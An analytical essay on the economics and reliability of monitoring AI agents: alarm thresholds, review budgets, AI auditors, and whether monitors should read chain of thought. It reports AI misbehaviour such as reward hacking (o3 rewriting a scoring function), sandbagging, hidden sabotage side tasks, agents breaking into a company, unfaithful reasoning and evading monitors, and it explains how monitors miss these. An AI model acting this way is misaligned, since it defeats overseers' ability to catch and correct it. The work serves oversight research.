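This does not refute Wang and colleagues, whose monitor checks an attempt repeatedly and learns from intermediate test results. But their cold restarts suggest something similar. With a full new budget, restarting on an alarm that tracked only task difficulty would gain roughly nothing. Cold restarts gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points across three models and two thresholds, so the monitor probably detects some bad attempts, but not many. Most of the 5.2-point gain with Qwen3.6-27B came from keeping the edits.

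### Measuring the response directly

The same calculation applies to milder interventions. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 and used its alarms either to undo an agent's last step or to add a warning. Let $r$ be the share of runs that would have failed but are rescued by the intervention, and $d$ the share of runs that would have succeeded but are ruined by it, each as a fraction of its own group. The gain is $(1-q)r-qd$. For a clean restart, $r=\tau p$ and $d=\phi(1-p)$, which gives Jain and Vedam's formula again.

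On multi-step research questions, undoing steps lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%. The same intervention left GLM-4.7's success rate at 70.3%. On simulated household tasks, warnings raised the success rate of the small model Qwen-3-8B from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating $r$ and $d$ in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. In their household pilot, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%, so intervening would help if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the full test showed a gain. The method is practical, but when the agent solves only one task in ten, the estimate of $d$ from a 50-task pilot depends on only about five tasks.

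Coding agents allow a more direct measurement than hospital patients do. When an alarm goes off, a company can copy the agent's files and conversation, let the original attempt finish and run a fresh one beside it, so it sees the results of both continuing and restarting. Jain and Vedam had no such pairs for a trained monitor. The experiment they propose would fix the monitor, its threshold, the budget and the type of restart in advance. It would then use new tasks to compare restarting on alarms with continuing and with restarting at a fixed time, and would count monitoring against the same budget.

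## Auditing agent logs with a limited number of human reviews

Running a second copy of an agent after every alarm takes only computing power, but if the overseer responds by having a person read the agent's log, reviewers' time is the scarce resource. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the number of transcripts at about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long. At 90 minutes per transcript, three people would have needed about 16 working weeks to read them all. The team gave most of the reading to AI models, for roughly $400,000, and warned that those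 models were often unreliable.

Budgets for routine review are also small. People at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from the company's monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, gives one audit per 10,000 agent actions as an example of a realistic budget.

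### When recall at a fixed false-positive rate is enough

With a small fixed budget, the simple measure recommended in *PSA*, recall at a low false-positive rate, can be all that an overseer needs to choose a monitor. With $\pi$ for the base rate and $w$ for the cost of a false alarm relative to one prevented harm, net benefit is

$$\pi\cdot\text{recall}-(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-positive rate}\cdot w.$$

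If every monitor runs at the same false-positive rate, the second term is the same for all of them. The difference in net benefit between two monitors is then $\pi$ times the difference in their recall, so net benefit and recall rank the monitors in the same order for any values of $\pi$ and $w$. The overseer still needs those values to decide whether to use any monitor. With 100 bad runs among 100,000, Monitor B at its 1% threshold has a positive net benefit only if a false alarm counts for less than about 6% as much as a prevented harm.

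Bad cases must also be rare for a fixed false-positive rate to mean a fixed workload. With 100 bad runs among 100,000, any monitor with a 1% false-positive rate raises between 999 and 1,099 alarms. If half the runs were bad, the number could be anywhere from 500 to 50,500, and it would be fairer to compare monitors at the same number of alarms. Alarms must also take about the same time to review. A monitor that mostly flags very long transcripts uses up a team's weekly review time sooner than its false-positive rate suggests. The harms must be similar too, because recall doesn't reflect the differences in severity that mattered in the permission check.

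Comparing monitors at one fixed budget can mislead a company that could hire more reviewers. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 10% in the same company lets Monitor A catch 65 more bad runs for 9,056 more reviews, or about 139 reviews per extra bad run. Monitor B catches only 15 more, at 600 reviews each. A company that compares the monitors only at a 1% false-positive rate will choose B, and may never find out that hiring more reviewers would have been worthwhile with A.

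Auditing can also reduce how many audits the overseer needs later. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studied this during training on programming problems, where a model can learn to exploit loopholes in the scoring (reward hacking). The audits covered a fixed fraction of the answers that had passed a weak check. When the researchers audited individual answers at random, 46% to 56% of answers late in training were still hacks, about the same as the 53% without audits. When they used one rule to choose which groups of answers to audit, hacking disappeared within about ten training steps in all three runs. That rule also used about half as many audits as random choice, because fewer answers passed the weak check once hacking had stopped. Counting the hacks caught per audit would not measure this reduction.

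Reviewing more runs is less attractive if reviewers tire. Suppose they recognise 90% of the bad runs they open when they review about a thousand runs, but only half when they review about ten thousand. At the looser threshold, which requires about ten thousand reviews, they would recognise about 48 of the 95 bad runs Monitor A flags. At the stricter threshold, which requires about a thousand, they would recognise 54 of the 60 that Monitor B flags. When both monitors create the same workload, tiredness alone does not change their ranking because it affects both equally. The ranking can change if one monitor flags mostly obvious cases and the other flags subtle ones that reviewers fail to recognise.

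### When to call a second monitor

Spending more on monitoring leaves a company less to spend on audits, so a better monitor can lower recall if it costs too much. In 2025, researchers published an algorithm for dividing one budget between the two. Their example uses a cheap activation probe and an expensive prompted monitor, with an audit as the safety intervention. The method also works when the intervention is a refusal or an edit.

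The aim is to audit as many misaligned (harmful) outputs as possible without exceeding an average cost $B$ on aligned (harmless) ones. With $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_a$ for the costs of the probe, the prompted monitor and an audit, the constraint is

$$c_1P(\text{probe}\mid\text{aligned})+c_2P(\text{prompted}\mid\text{aligned})+c_aP(\text{audit}\mid\text{aligned})\le B.$$

The researchers measure costs on aligned outputs because misaligned ones are rare and false alarms make up much of the expense. In the example, the probe costs a millionth of a dollar per output, the prompted monitor costs one dollar, an audit costs about 20 dollars, and the budget is one dollar. If one output in a thousand is misaligned, auditing nearly all the misaligned ones adds only about 2 cents to the average cost. If 2% were misaligned, it would add about 37 cents, so the company would overspend unless it also counted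 the cost of misaligned outputs.

The algorithm works backwards from the last decision, which is whether to audit an output once the monitors have scored it. For a combination of scores $m$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\ell(m)=\frac{P(m\mid\text{misaligned})}{P(m\mid\text{aligned})}.$$

The likelihood ratio at a given monitor score is the recall gained per unit of false-positive rate by auditing outputs with that score. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule is therefore to audit the outputs with the highest ratios first and continue until no reviews are left. When all bad outputs are equally harmful, this order is the same as sorting by the probability that an output is bad.

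That order can differ from the order of the raw scores. Suppose 2% of misaligned outputs and 1% of aligned ones score 9, while 30% of misaligned outputs and 3% of aligned ones score 7. The ratio is 2 for the 9s and 10 for the 7s. An overseer who can audit 3% of aligned outputs catches 30% of the misaligned ones by auditing all the 7s. If the overseer audits the 9s first, they can audit only two thirds of the 7s and catch 22% of the misaligned outputs in total.

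The algorithm then moves back one step and decides when to call the prompted monitor. The rule for calling it determines how much money is left for audits and which scores the overseer will have when choosing what to audit. The algorithm tries a grid of rules, finds the best audits for each, and keeps the rule with the highest recall. This brute-force search is practical for two to four monitors.

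In the example, the best rule calls the prompted monitor only when the probe's score is between −0.01 and 2.18. Outputs that score above this range go straight to an audit, and those below it get no further attention. The prompted monitor is worth paying for mainly in the middle range, where its result is more likely to change the decision. This range contains 19.6% of aligned outputs, so monitoring costs 19.6 cents per aligned output. The remaining 80.4 cents pay for audits of about 4% of aligned outputs. With this rule, audits catch 93.7% of misaligned outputs.

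The prompted monitor alone could hardly match this. Running it on every output would use the whole dollar and leave nothing for audits. To catch 93.7% of misaligned outputs, a company would have to run it on roughly 94% of all outputs. That would leave about 6 cents, enough to audit 0.3% of the aligned outputs, so the monitor would have to be almost perfect.

The probe alone is a stronger baseline. Since it costs almost nothing, a company using only the probe could audit 5% of aligned outputs instead of 4%. The second monitor has to find more misaligned outputs than that extra percentage point of audits would. In this example it did, since the search included rules that never call the second monitor but selected one that does. But this comparison uses the same data that was used to choose the rule, so the gain could be smaller on new data.

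The likelihood ratios are another source of error because the researchers had to estimate them from a limited sample. The resulting rule can be erratic, for example by auditing an output that scores 7.2 before some that score higher. A model that learned which higher scores get lower priority could aim for them. Smoothing the estimates more heavily produced a rule in which a higher score never made an audit less likely, and recall fell only from 93.79% to 93.19%. The researchers said they would prefer the smoother rule in a real deployment, which seems right given the small loss of recall.

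The constraint also applies only on average, so a busy day can exceed it. A company can buy more computing power that day, but its reviewers can't read twice as many logs.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a similar idea on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of agents' behaviour. It used a set of rules, called a gate, to decide when a language model should audit an agent's actions.

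| Method | Unsafe traces detected | Safe traces flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated audit | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
| Gated audit, untuned | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Gated audit, tuned | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The untuned gate saved tokens but cut recall by more than half and slightly increased false alarms. Tuning used a language model to revise both the gate's rules and the audit prompt, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gate alone. If 1% of 10,000 traces were unsafe, the tuned version would detect about 9 fewer unsafe traces than the ungated audit and raise 584 fewer false alarms. A team with few reviewers would probably accept that trade-off.

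### AI auditors on METR's transcripts

AI models can read logs first, and people can check what the models flag. To test monitors for this job, METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. Contractors and METR employees reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 benign runs and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. The collection includes 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking. Most examples of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) came from instructing a model to sabotage its task. A second model then edited the instruction out of the first model's reasoning.

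METR reported monitoring results only on the reviewed runs, where its best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a 5% false-positive rate. It estimated that 6% of the 8,229 unreviewed runs presumed benign were mislabeled, so a perfect monitor tested on those runs would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%.

Hall and Thompson reran the tests in October 2026 with two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so that they could compare the results, and they added a second data set of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

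At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a program that solved contest problems. It instead changed the scoring function so that every submission passed, and every auditor flagged the run.

OpenTools' news article *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, evidently about the same study, gives GPT-5's recall on reward hacking as 98% and the range for sandbagging as 71% to 81%. If the test used all 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, 98% would mean about two misses. The article also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. With 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, that precision would correspond to a base rate of about 3.3%.

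These figures may be too optimistic for sabotage by a capable model. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that the collection has no severe natural case of sandbagging. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) used harder cases. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each at least partially identified 17 of 33 sabotage methods across two audits of each transcript.

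### Reviewer hours per true catch

METR does not consider the share of bad runs in MALT a meaningful base rate, because the researchers went looking for them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) offers more realistic rates. Among 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, about 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. These categories differ from reward hacking, but the rates are a reasonable starting point.

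If each review takes $t$ hours, the time per true catch is

$$\frac{t}{\text{precision}}=t\left(1+\frac{(1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-positive rate}}{\pi\cdot\text{recall}}\right).$$

The table applies this to an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The 15-minute review time is an assumption about how long someone might need for a summary. The 90-minute review time is roughly how long human auditors had for each transcript in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*.

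| Base rate | Flags per 100,000 logs | Precision | Hours per catch, 15-minute reviews | Hours per catch, 90-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51,500 | 95% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 6,860 | 29% | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 5,930 | 17% | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.1% | 5,093 | 1.9% | 13.0 | 78.0 |

At a base rate of 2%, finding one bad run takes less than a working day even with long reviews, which many companies would consider a small amount of time for a serious problem. At 0.1%, it takes about two working weeks. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad run they open. If they recognise only half, finding each one takes twice as long.

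A second AI model could reduce the work by checking each flag before a person sees it, as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* did for every case flagged as severe. Suppose the second model keeps 95% of the true alarms and rejects 90% of the false ones. At a base rate of 2%, precision rises to 79%, and if each review takes 90 minutes, reviewers spend an average of 1.9 hours per true alarm they find. But two language models may well make the same mistake on the same log. If the second model rejected only half the false alarms, reviewers would spend 3.5 hours per true alarm.

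A monitor can raise more flags than reviewers can handle even when each catch takes little review time. A company with 100,000 logs a week and time to review only 30 false alarms needs a false-positive rate of 0.03%. MALT's 1,014 reviewed benign runs are far too few to measure recall at such a strict threshold.

Redwood Research found that the ROC curve tends to be straight at low false-positive rates when both axes show log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. A researcher may therefore be able to measure recall at two thresholds and extend the line to estimate it at a stricter one. Suppose the auditor with 98% recall at a 5% false-positive rate has 90% recall at 1%. A straight line through those points gives a recall of about 20% at 0.03%. This extrapolates well beyond the data, so a company should treat it as a rough warning of how far recall may fall under a tight review budget. The company would also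 need to use the same units as Redwood, which counts false positives per action and recall per trajectory, a whole sequence of actions.

At a base rate of 0.1%, the stricter threshold would produce about 20 true alarms and 30 false ones. With 90-minute reviews, each catch would take 3.8 hours, compared with 78 at the looser threshold, but the stricter threshold would miss about 80 of the 100 bad runs. Hours per catch usually fall as the auditor flags fewer, more obvious cases, so they aren't enough on their own to choose a threshold. The overseer should compare the extra hours needed for each additional catch with the harm that the catch prevents.

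### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The second claim holds only if someone knows the false-positive rate precisely. The usual correction estimates the base rate as

$$\hat\pi=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

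Suppose the true base rate is 2%, recall is 98%, and an analyst believes that the false-positive rate is 5%. The formula then estimates a base rate of 0.9% if the false-positive rate is really 4%, and 3.1% if it is really 6%. A test on 1,014 benign runs can't rule out either value, and the false-positive rate on a company's own logs may be even further from 5%.

A team can estimate the base rate better by having humans review a random sample of the flags. Of the 6,860 flags in the 2% row of the table, they could review 200 and find that about 57 are real. Multiplying that share by the proportion of logs flagged, then dividing by recall, gives a base rate of 2.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 2.5%. The reviews would take 300 hours at 90 minutes each. This estimate doesn't depend on a false-positive rate measured elsewhere, but it still depends on recall and the reviewers' judgement.

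## Giving an automated monitor the agent's reasoning to read

An AI auditor's recall also depends on what it reads. An agent's log contains its actions, such as commands and file edits, and usually its chain of thought. Passing the chain of thought to a monitor means paying for more tokens, but the monitor may then detect why the agent acted as it did. In some tests from 2026, however, language models judged agents less well after reading more of the log. Good's theorem suggests that extra information has no disadvantage beyond its price for a user who reasons correctly, since that user can ignore whatever doesn't help, but language models do not always reason correctly.

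### Four levels of access

*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026) compared monitors in three environments: SHADE-Arena (long personal-assistant tasks), MLE-Sabotage (machine-learning engineering) and BigCodeBench-Sabotage (single-step programming problems). In malicious runs, the agent had an ordinary task and a harmful side task, which it had to complete without alerting the monitor. In baseline runs, it had only the ordinary task. The researchers counted every tool call as an action and everything else the agent wrote as chain of thought.

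| Monitor | What the scoring model reads |
|---|---|
| Action-only | The agent's actions |
| Reasoning-only | The agent's chain of thought |
| Full access | Both |
| Extract-and-evaluate | A description of the ordinary task, and excerpts that another model chose after reading both |

The main measure was log-AUROC, the area under the ROC curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale. This gives strict thresholds much more weight. A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the score depends on the false-positive rate at which the scale starts. On a scale from 0.1% to 100%, Monitor A from the first section would score about 0.53 and Monitor B about 0.57, although A has the higher ordinary AUROC.

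Extract-and-evaluate scored highest in seven of eight pairings of a monitor model with an environment. Full access scored highest in the other pairing, which had Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the monitor in SHADE-Arena. The action-only monitor, which sees none of the agent's reasoning, was never the best and was the worst in five of the eight pairings.

The largest gain was on BigCodeBench-Sabotage with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor. Across five agents that reason before answering, extract-and-evaluate raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 16.8 percentage points over the best alternative. A company with 100 bad runs among 100,000 would catch about 17 more of them, with the same roughly 1,000 false alarms. If catching a bad run prevents 100 units of harm, the gain is about 1,700 units minus the cost of the extra model call.

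Replacing only the scoring model with the stronger GPT-4.1 increased the advantage to 31.5 points. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the alternatives had to use the weaker model throughout. Still, the result suggests spending money on a stronger scoring model, which adds little to the cost because the excerpts it reads are much shorter than the log.

The researchers call their finding a "less-is-more effect", but only the scoring model receives less information. The extracting model reads the full log, so the two models together have as much information as the full-access monitor. They also process it in two steps, and some of the gain may come from the second step rather than from the shorter text. The result is compatible with Good's theorem and shows that the full-access monitor got less value from the log than the log could provide.

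The logs were between 1,000 and 40,000 tokens long, far shorter than many of those from the Hugging Face attack. The researchers do not yet recommend extract-and-evaluate for practical use, partly because its results were weaker in SHADE-Arena.

### The test in which misses rose from 19% to 51%

In a newer test, a much stronger monitor missed far more violations when it also read the agent's reasoning. According to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check records of an older model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated security exercise. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

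OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes tests of its new model. Exame notes that the card does not give the number of records in this comparison or explain the higher miss rate.

If both conditions used the same records, there must have been at least 37, because no smaller number could give both 19% and 51% after rounding. With 37 records in each condition, a standard 95% interval for the increase would run from about 12 to 52 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But this assumes that the records are independent. If many of them came from a few nearly identical scenarios, the evidence would be weaker. The study of information access accounted for this by grouping runs with the same tasks when calculating its intervals.

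Exame gives no false-positive rates, which matter more than the sample size. Reading the reasoning may have made the monitor more lenient towards every record, in which case a lower threshold for flagging might recover most of the lost recall. Or it may have made violations harder to distinguish from permitted behaviour, which no threshold can correct.

In the company with 100 bad runs among 100,000, a rise in the miss rate from 19% to 51% lets 32 more bad runs through. If each missed bad run does 100 units of harm and each false alarm does 1, giving the monitor the reasoning would have to prevent 3,200 false alarms, or 3.2% of all good runs, to make up for the extra misses. If the monitor flagged fewer than 3.2% of good runs when it read only the actions, even eliminating every false alarm would not be enough.

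### Evidence that reasoning helps

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite result on a broader set of tests. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, served as the monitor and answered questions about what an agent had done, and the researchers compared its answers with labels. The questions covered whether a hint or another change to the prompt had influenced the agent's answer, which steps the agent had taken to solve a problem, and whether its output had a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor did substantially better when it could read the chain of thought, alone or with the actions, than when it could read only the actions. Longer chains of thought generally made the agent easier to monitor.

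The tests measure different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A log of actions can show that an agent entered a forbidden system, but it often can't show whether a hint changed an answer. OpenAI similarly expects actions alone to reveal many highly destructive acts, but notes that deliberate underperformance can look just like a lack of ability. Reasoning text should therefore be most useful when the overseer's response depends on the agent's intention.

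OpenAI summarises its results with g-mean², the product of recall and one minus the false-positive rate. This penalises a monitor that flags everything, but it is poorly suited to an overseer who rarely sees misbehaviour. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.81, while one with 75% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scores 0.74. In the company with 100 bad runs, if the overseer stopped every flagged run, the first monitor would do net harm of 990 units and the second would do net good of 6,501 units. A higher g-mean² when the monitor reads the chain of thought is good evidence that the chain of thought contains useful information, but it doesn't settle whether a particular company should have its monitor read it.

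### Lower monitorability in newer models

An agent's reasoning can help a monitor only if it contains evidence the monitor can use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that monitorability fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The technology news site The Stack reports that AISI also found GPT-6 Astra more opaque than its predecessors.

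GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its chain of thought at most lengths and from the full log, but easier to monitor from its actions. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence, some of them empty or nearly empty. In several environments, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared chains of thought of similar length. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where a patient's opinion influenced the model's answers to health questions. In the health test, the model's reasoning justified the changed answers on grounds that appeared independent of the patient's opinion.

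The better result from actions is only partly good news. In two environments, GPT-6 Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in SHADE-Arena, the model scored better because it was worse at hiding the violation, and OpenAI says it intended to hide the violation no less than before. That advantage could disappear as models become more capable.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their own chain of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. These results measure ability and don't show that the model normally disguises its reasoning. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

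Access to both sources can still work very well. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sabotage reconstructed company systems, a monitor that was designed for the test and read the full log caught almost all of the successful sabotage. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much worse. But the researchers set up the full-log monitor for high recall with little concern for precision, so the result shows what a monitor can detect, not whether a team of reviewers could handle the number of alerts.

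Lower monitorability also makes it harder to tell whether a new model behaves better. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models had misbehaved in 500 tasks, and the monitor caught 80% of the older model's cases but only 40% of the newer model's, correct flags would fall from 400 to 200 with no change in behaviour. GPT-6 Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the actual drop in flags is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but the number of flags alone can't show how much of it reflects better behaviour.

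### Why more text can make a monitor worse

The study of information access examined transcripts for an explanation. The agents often described the harmful side task openly, sometimes quoting it. The monitors then tended to assume that the user had asked for it, even though they could also see the user's actual instructions. The scoring model was usually better at noticing the mismatch when it read only excerpts. In SHADE-Arena, however, the model that extracted the excerpts often accepted the side task as harmless and left out the most suspicious passages, which explains the weaker results there.

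Good's proof does not cover this, because it requires correct reasoning, and accepting the agent's account at face value is one of the failures Geanakoplos lists. A monitor should weigh a justification by how much more often a good agent would write it than a bad one. If both would write it equally often, it should not change the level of suspicion based on the agent's actions.

The same applies when the reasoning contains no admission. Exame describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Suppose a monitor thinks there is a 50% chance that Claude used a hint, and that Claude never mentions one it did not use. If the chain of thought mentions no hint, the probability should fall to

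$$\frac{0.5\times0.75}{0.5\times0.75+0.5\times1}\approx0.43.$$

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, a monitor would be badly mistaken to take that as proof that the model didn't use the hint. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

Written reasoning can still be useful when it doesn't mention a hint. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that would fail Anthropic's kind of test passed other measures of faithfulness. A more careful reader might therefore find evidence that a search for explicit admissions misses.

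The test's design may also explain part of the justification effect. The researchers had told the agents to carry out the side task, so an agent that cited an instruction was telling the truth. An agent that misbehaved on its own initiative would have no such instruction to cite. It might invent an excuse, but it is unknown whether monitors would find that equally convincing.

A long log can also make sabotage harder for a monitor to detect. Two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with extended reasoning and one without, attempted the same subtle sabotage in BigCodeBench-Sabotage. The reasoning-only monitor caught 20.0% of the sabotage by the version with extended reasoning and 61.7% by the version without it, even though the latter's transcripts were about a tenth as long. According to the researchers, signs of sabotage were easier to find in the shorter transcripts, and the monitor gave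 unusually low scores to harmless runs by the version without extended reasoning, which made its sabotage stand out.

With the best filtering, however, models with extended reasoning were easier to catch than their counterparts in all four comparisons. The longer text therefore contained more useful evidence, but the simpler monitor couldn't use it. Filtering also helped GPT-4.1-mini more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every environment, as one would expect if weaker models struggle more with long texts.

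Good's theorem assumes that using information takes no resources. That assumption fails for a monitor with limited ability to process text, even if tokens cost nothing, because a passage it can't use may make it overlook one it could have used.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can raise false alarms as well as miss bad behavior. On one set of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol considered or tried improper shortcuts and then abandoned them, so its chain of thought looked suspicious to the monitor even though the final solution was honest. Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the overseer wants to know. Someone deciding whether to accept the code should care about the solution, while someone studying the model's tendencies might also want to see the abandoned attempts.

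Another possible cause is that the agent and monitor share blind spots. According to Exame, AISI warns that models from the same family may fail on the same cases. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. If the agent and monitor both mistakenly believe an action is allowed, an overseer who treats their agreement as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

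But GPT-6.2 Astra belonged to the same family as the agent in both conditions. A shared blind spot can explain the rise from 19% to 51% only if it is specific to the reasoning text, for example if related models accept the same excuses. The study of information access offers little support for this. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, also did worse with full access when it monitored Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Full access was best in only one pairing, Claude monitoring Claude.

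Good's theorem also assumes that observing the source doesn't change it. SHADE-Arena told some agents that they could reason in private, then showed their reasoning to the monitor anyway. Monitors that read reasoning became much better at catching these agents, while the action-only monitor's results hardly changed. A company that starts reading chains of thought may therefore learn less from them once its agents can tell they are being read.

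### Comparing the same monitor with and without each source

A company can find out whether the reasoning helps by running the same monitor twice on the same labelled logs, once with the chain of thought and once without. The agent's behaviour is then identical in both conditions, so any difference comes from the monitor. Write $\Delta R$ for the change in recall when the monitor gets the additional source, $\Delta F$ for the change in its false-positive rate and $\Delta c$ for the added cost per run, in units of one prevented harm. With $\pi$ for the base rate and $w$ for the relative cost of a false alarm, the change in net benefit is

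$$\pi\,\Delta R-(1-\pi)\,w\,\Delta F-\Delta c.$$

It is useful to record which runs change, not only the totals. These invented results come from 200 bad runs and 2,000 good ones.

| | Flagged both times | Flagged only from actions | Flagged only with reasoning | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 110 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Good runs | 10 | 10 | 50 | 1,930 |

When the monitor reads only the agent's actions, it has a recall of 65% and a false-positive rate of 1%. When it also reads the reasoning, recall rises to 80% and the false-positive rate to 3%. It could also read every log both ways and flag a run that looks bad on either reading, which gives a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%. The next table shows what each option would be worth to the company with 100 bad runs among 100,000, before subtracting the cost of running the monitor. As before, stopping a good run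 wastes 1 unit.

| Harm prevented per bad run stopped | Actions only | With reasoning | Either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,501 | 5,003 | 5,504 |
| 500 | 31,501 | 37,003 | 41,504 |

At 100 units per bad run, adding the reasoning raises recall by 15 points but makes the monitor less valuable. Reading each log both with and without the reasoning gains only 3 units over reading the actions alone, which would surely not justify 100,000 additional readings. At 500 units per bad run, adding the reasoning makes the monitor more valuable, and reading each log both ways is better still because each reading catches bad runs the other misses.

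Part of the difference may come from the threshold, since the same cut-off produced three times as many false alarms when the monitor read the reasoning. The company should also compare the monitor with and without the reasoning at thresholds that give reviewers the same workload. It should choose those thresholds on one set of logs and measure the results on another. If the gain disappears, the reasoning had mainly made the monitor more likely to raise an alarm.

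The same procedure works for other sources, such as tool outputs or extracted passages. The company can add or remove one source at a time and repeat the comparison with a monitor from another model family. If AISI had been free to give full chains of thought to a monitor from another family, it could have tested whether the 51% was specific to OpenAI's models. Testing each source separately matters because sources can overlap. Excerpts may greatly help a monitor that otherwise sees only a log of actions, but add nothing for one that already reads the full reasoning well.

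A comparison that uses only logs from artificial tests may be misleading. Exame cites an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reasoning that often mentions a test could make a monitor more or less suspicious, and either effect would be smaller in ordinary work. The comparison should therefore include real logs, even though they will contain few confirmed cases of bad behavior.

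Stored logs also can't show how agents would react to a monitor that reads their reasoning. To measure that, the company would have to decide at random, before each run, whether the monitor will read the chain of thought. It would give the agent the information about monitoring that it would normally have in that condition, then compare the damage in the two groups of runs.

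## When the AI system reports on itself

A self-report is a statement by the monitored AI system about its own behaviour. Unlike the system's chain of thought, it is addressed to the overseer. It may be an answer to a question, a flag raised during a task or an admission in the final summary of the work. Self-reports take little effort to collect, because nobody has to read the whole log. But the alarm has to come from the system that misbehaved, so the overseer has to decide what to conclude from a run without a report.

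### Models trained to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a method for training models to confess. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) write that the model admits its violations after it finishes a task. The training rewards honest reporting, but *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* objects that it targets only a narrow class of behaviours fixed in advance. A confession comes too late to prevent the violation, but it can affect whether someone accepts the work or opens the log. Golchin and Wetter mention no test of whether confessions changed what overseers did.

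Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a related method in *Spilling the Beans*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, correctly half the time, and then said honestly whether its answer was true. None of these exchanges involved a hidden objective. The researchers then gave the model four longer tasks, each with a second objective that they told it to keep secret, such as sharing the user's location with an outside address.

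When questioned afterwards, the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted that it had a hidden objective. Its F1 score was 0.98, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of control cases. The original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored zero. With only 20 control transcripts per task, the test is too small to measure very low false-positive rates.

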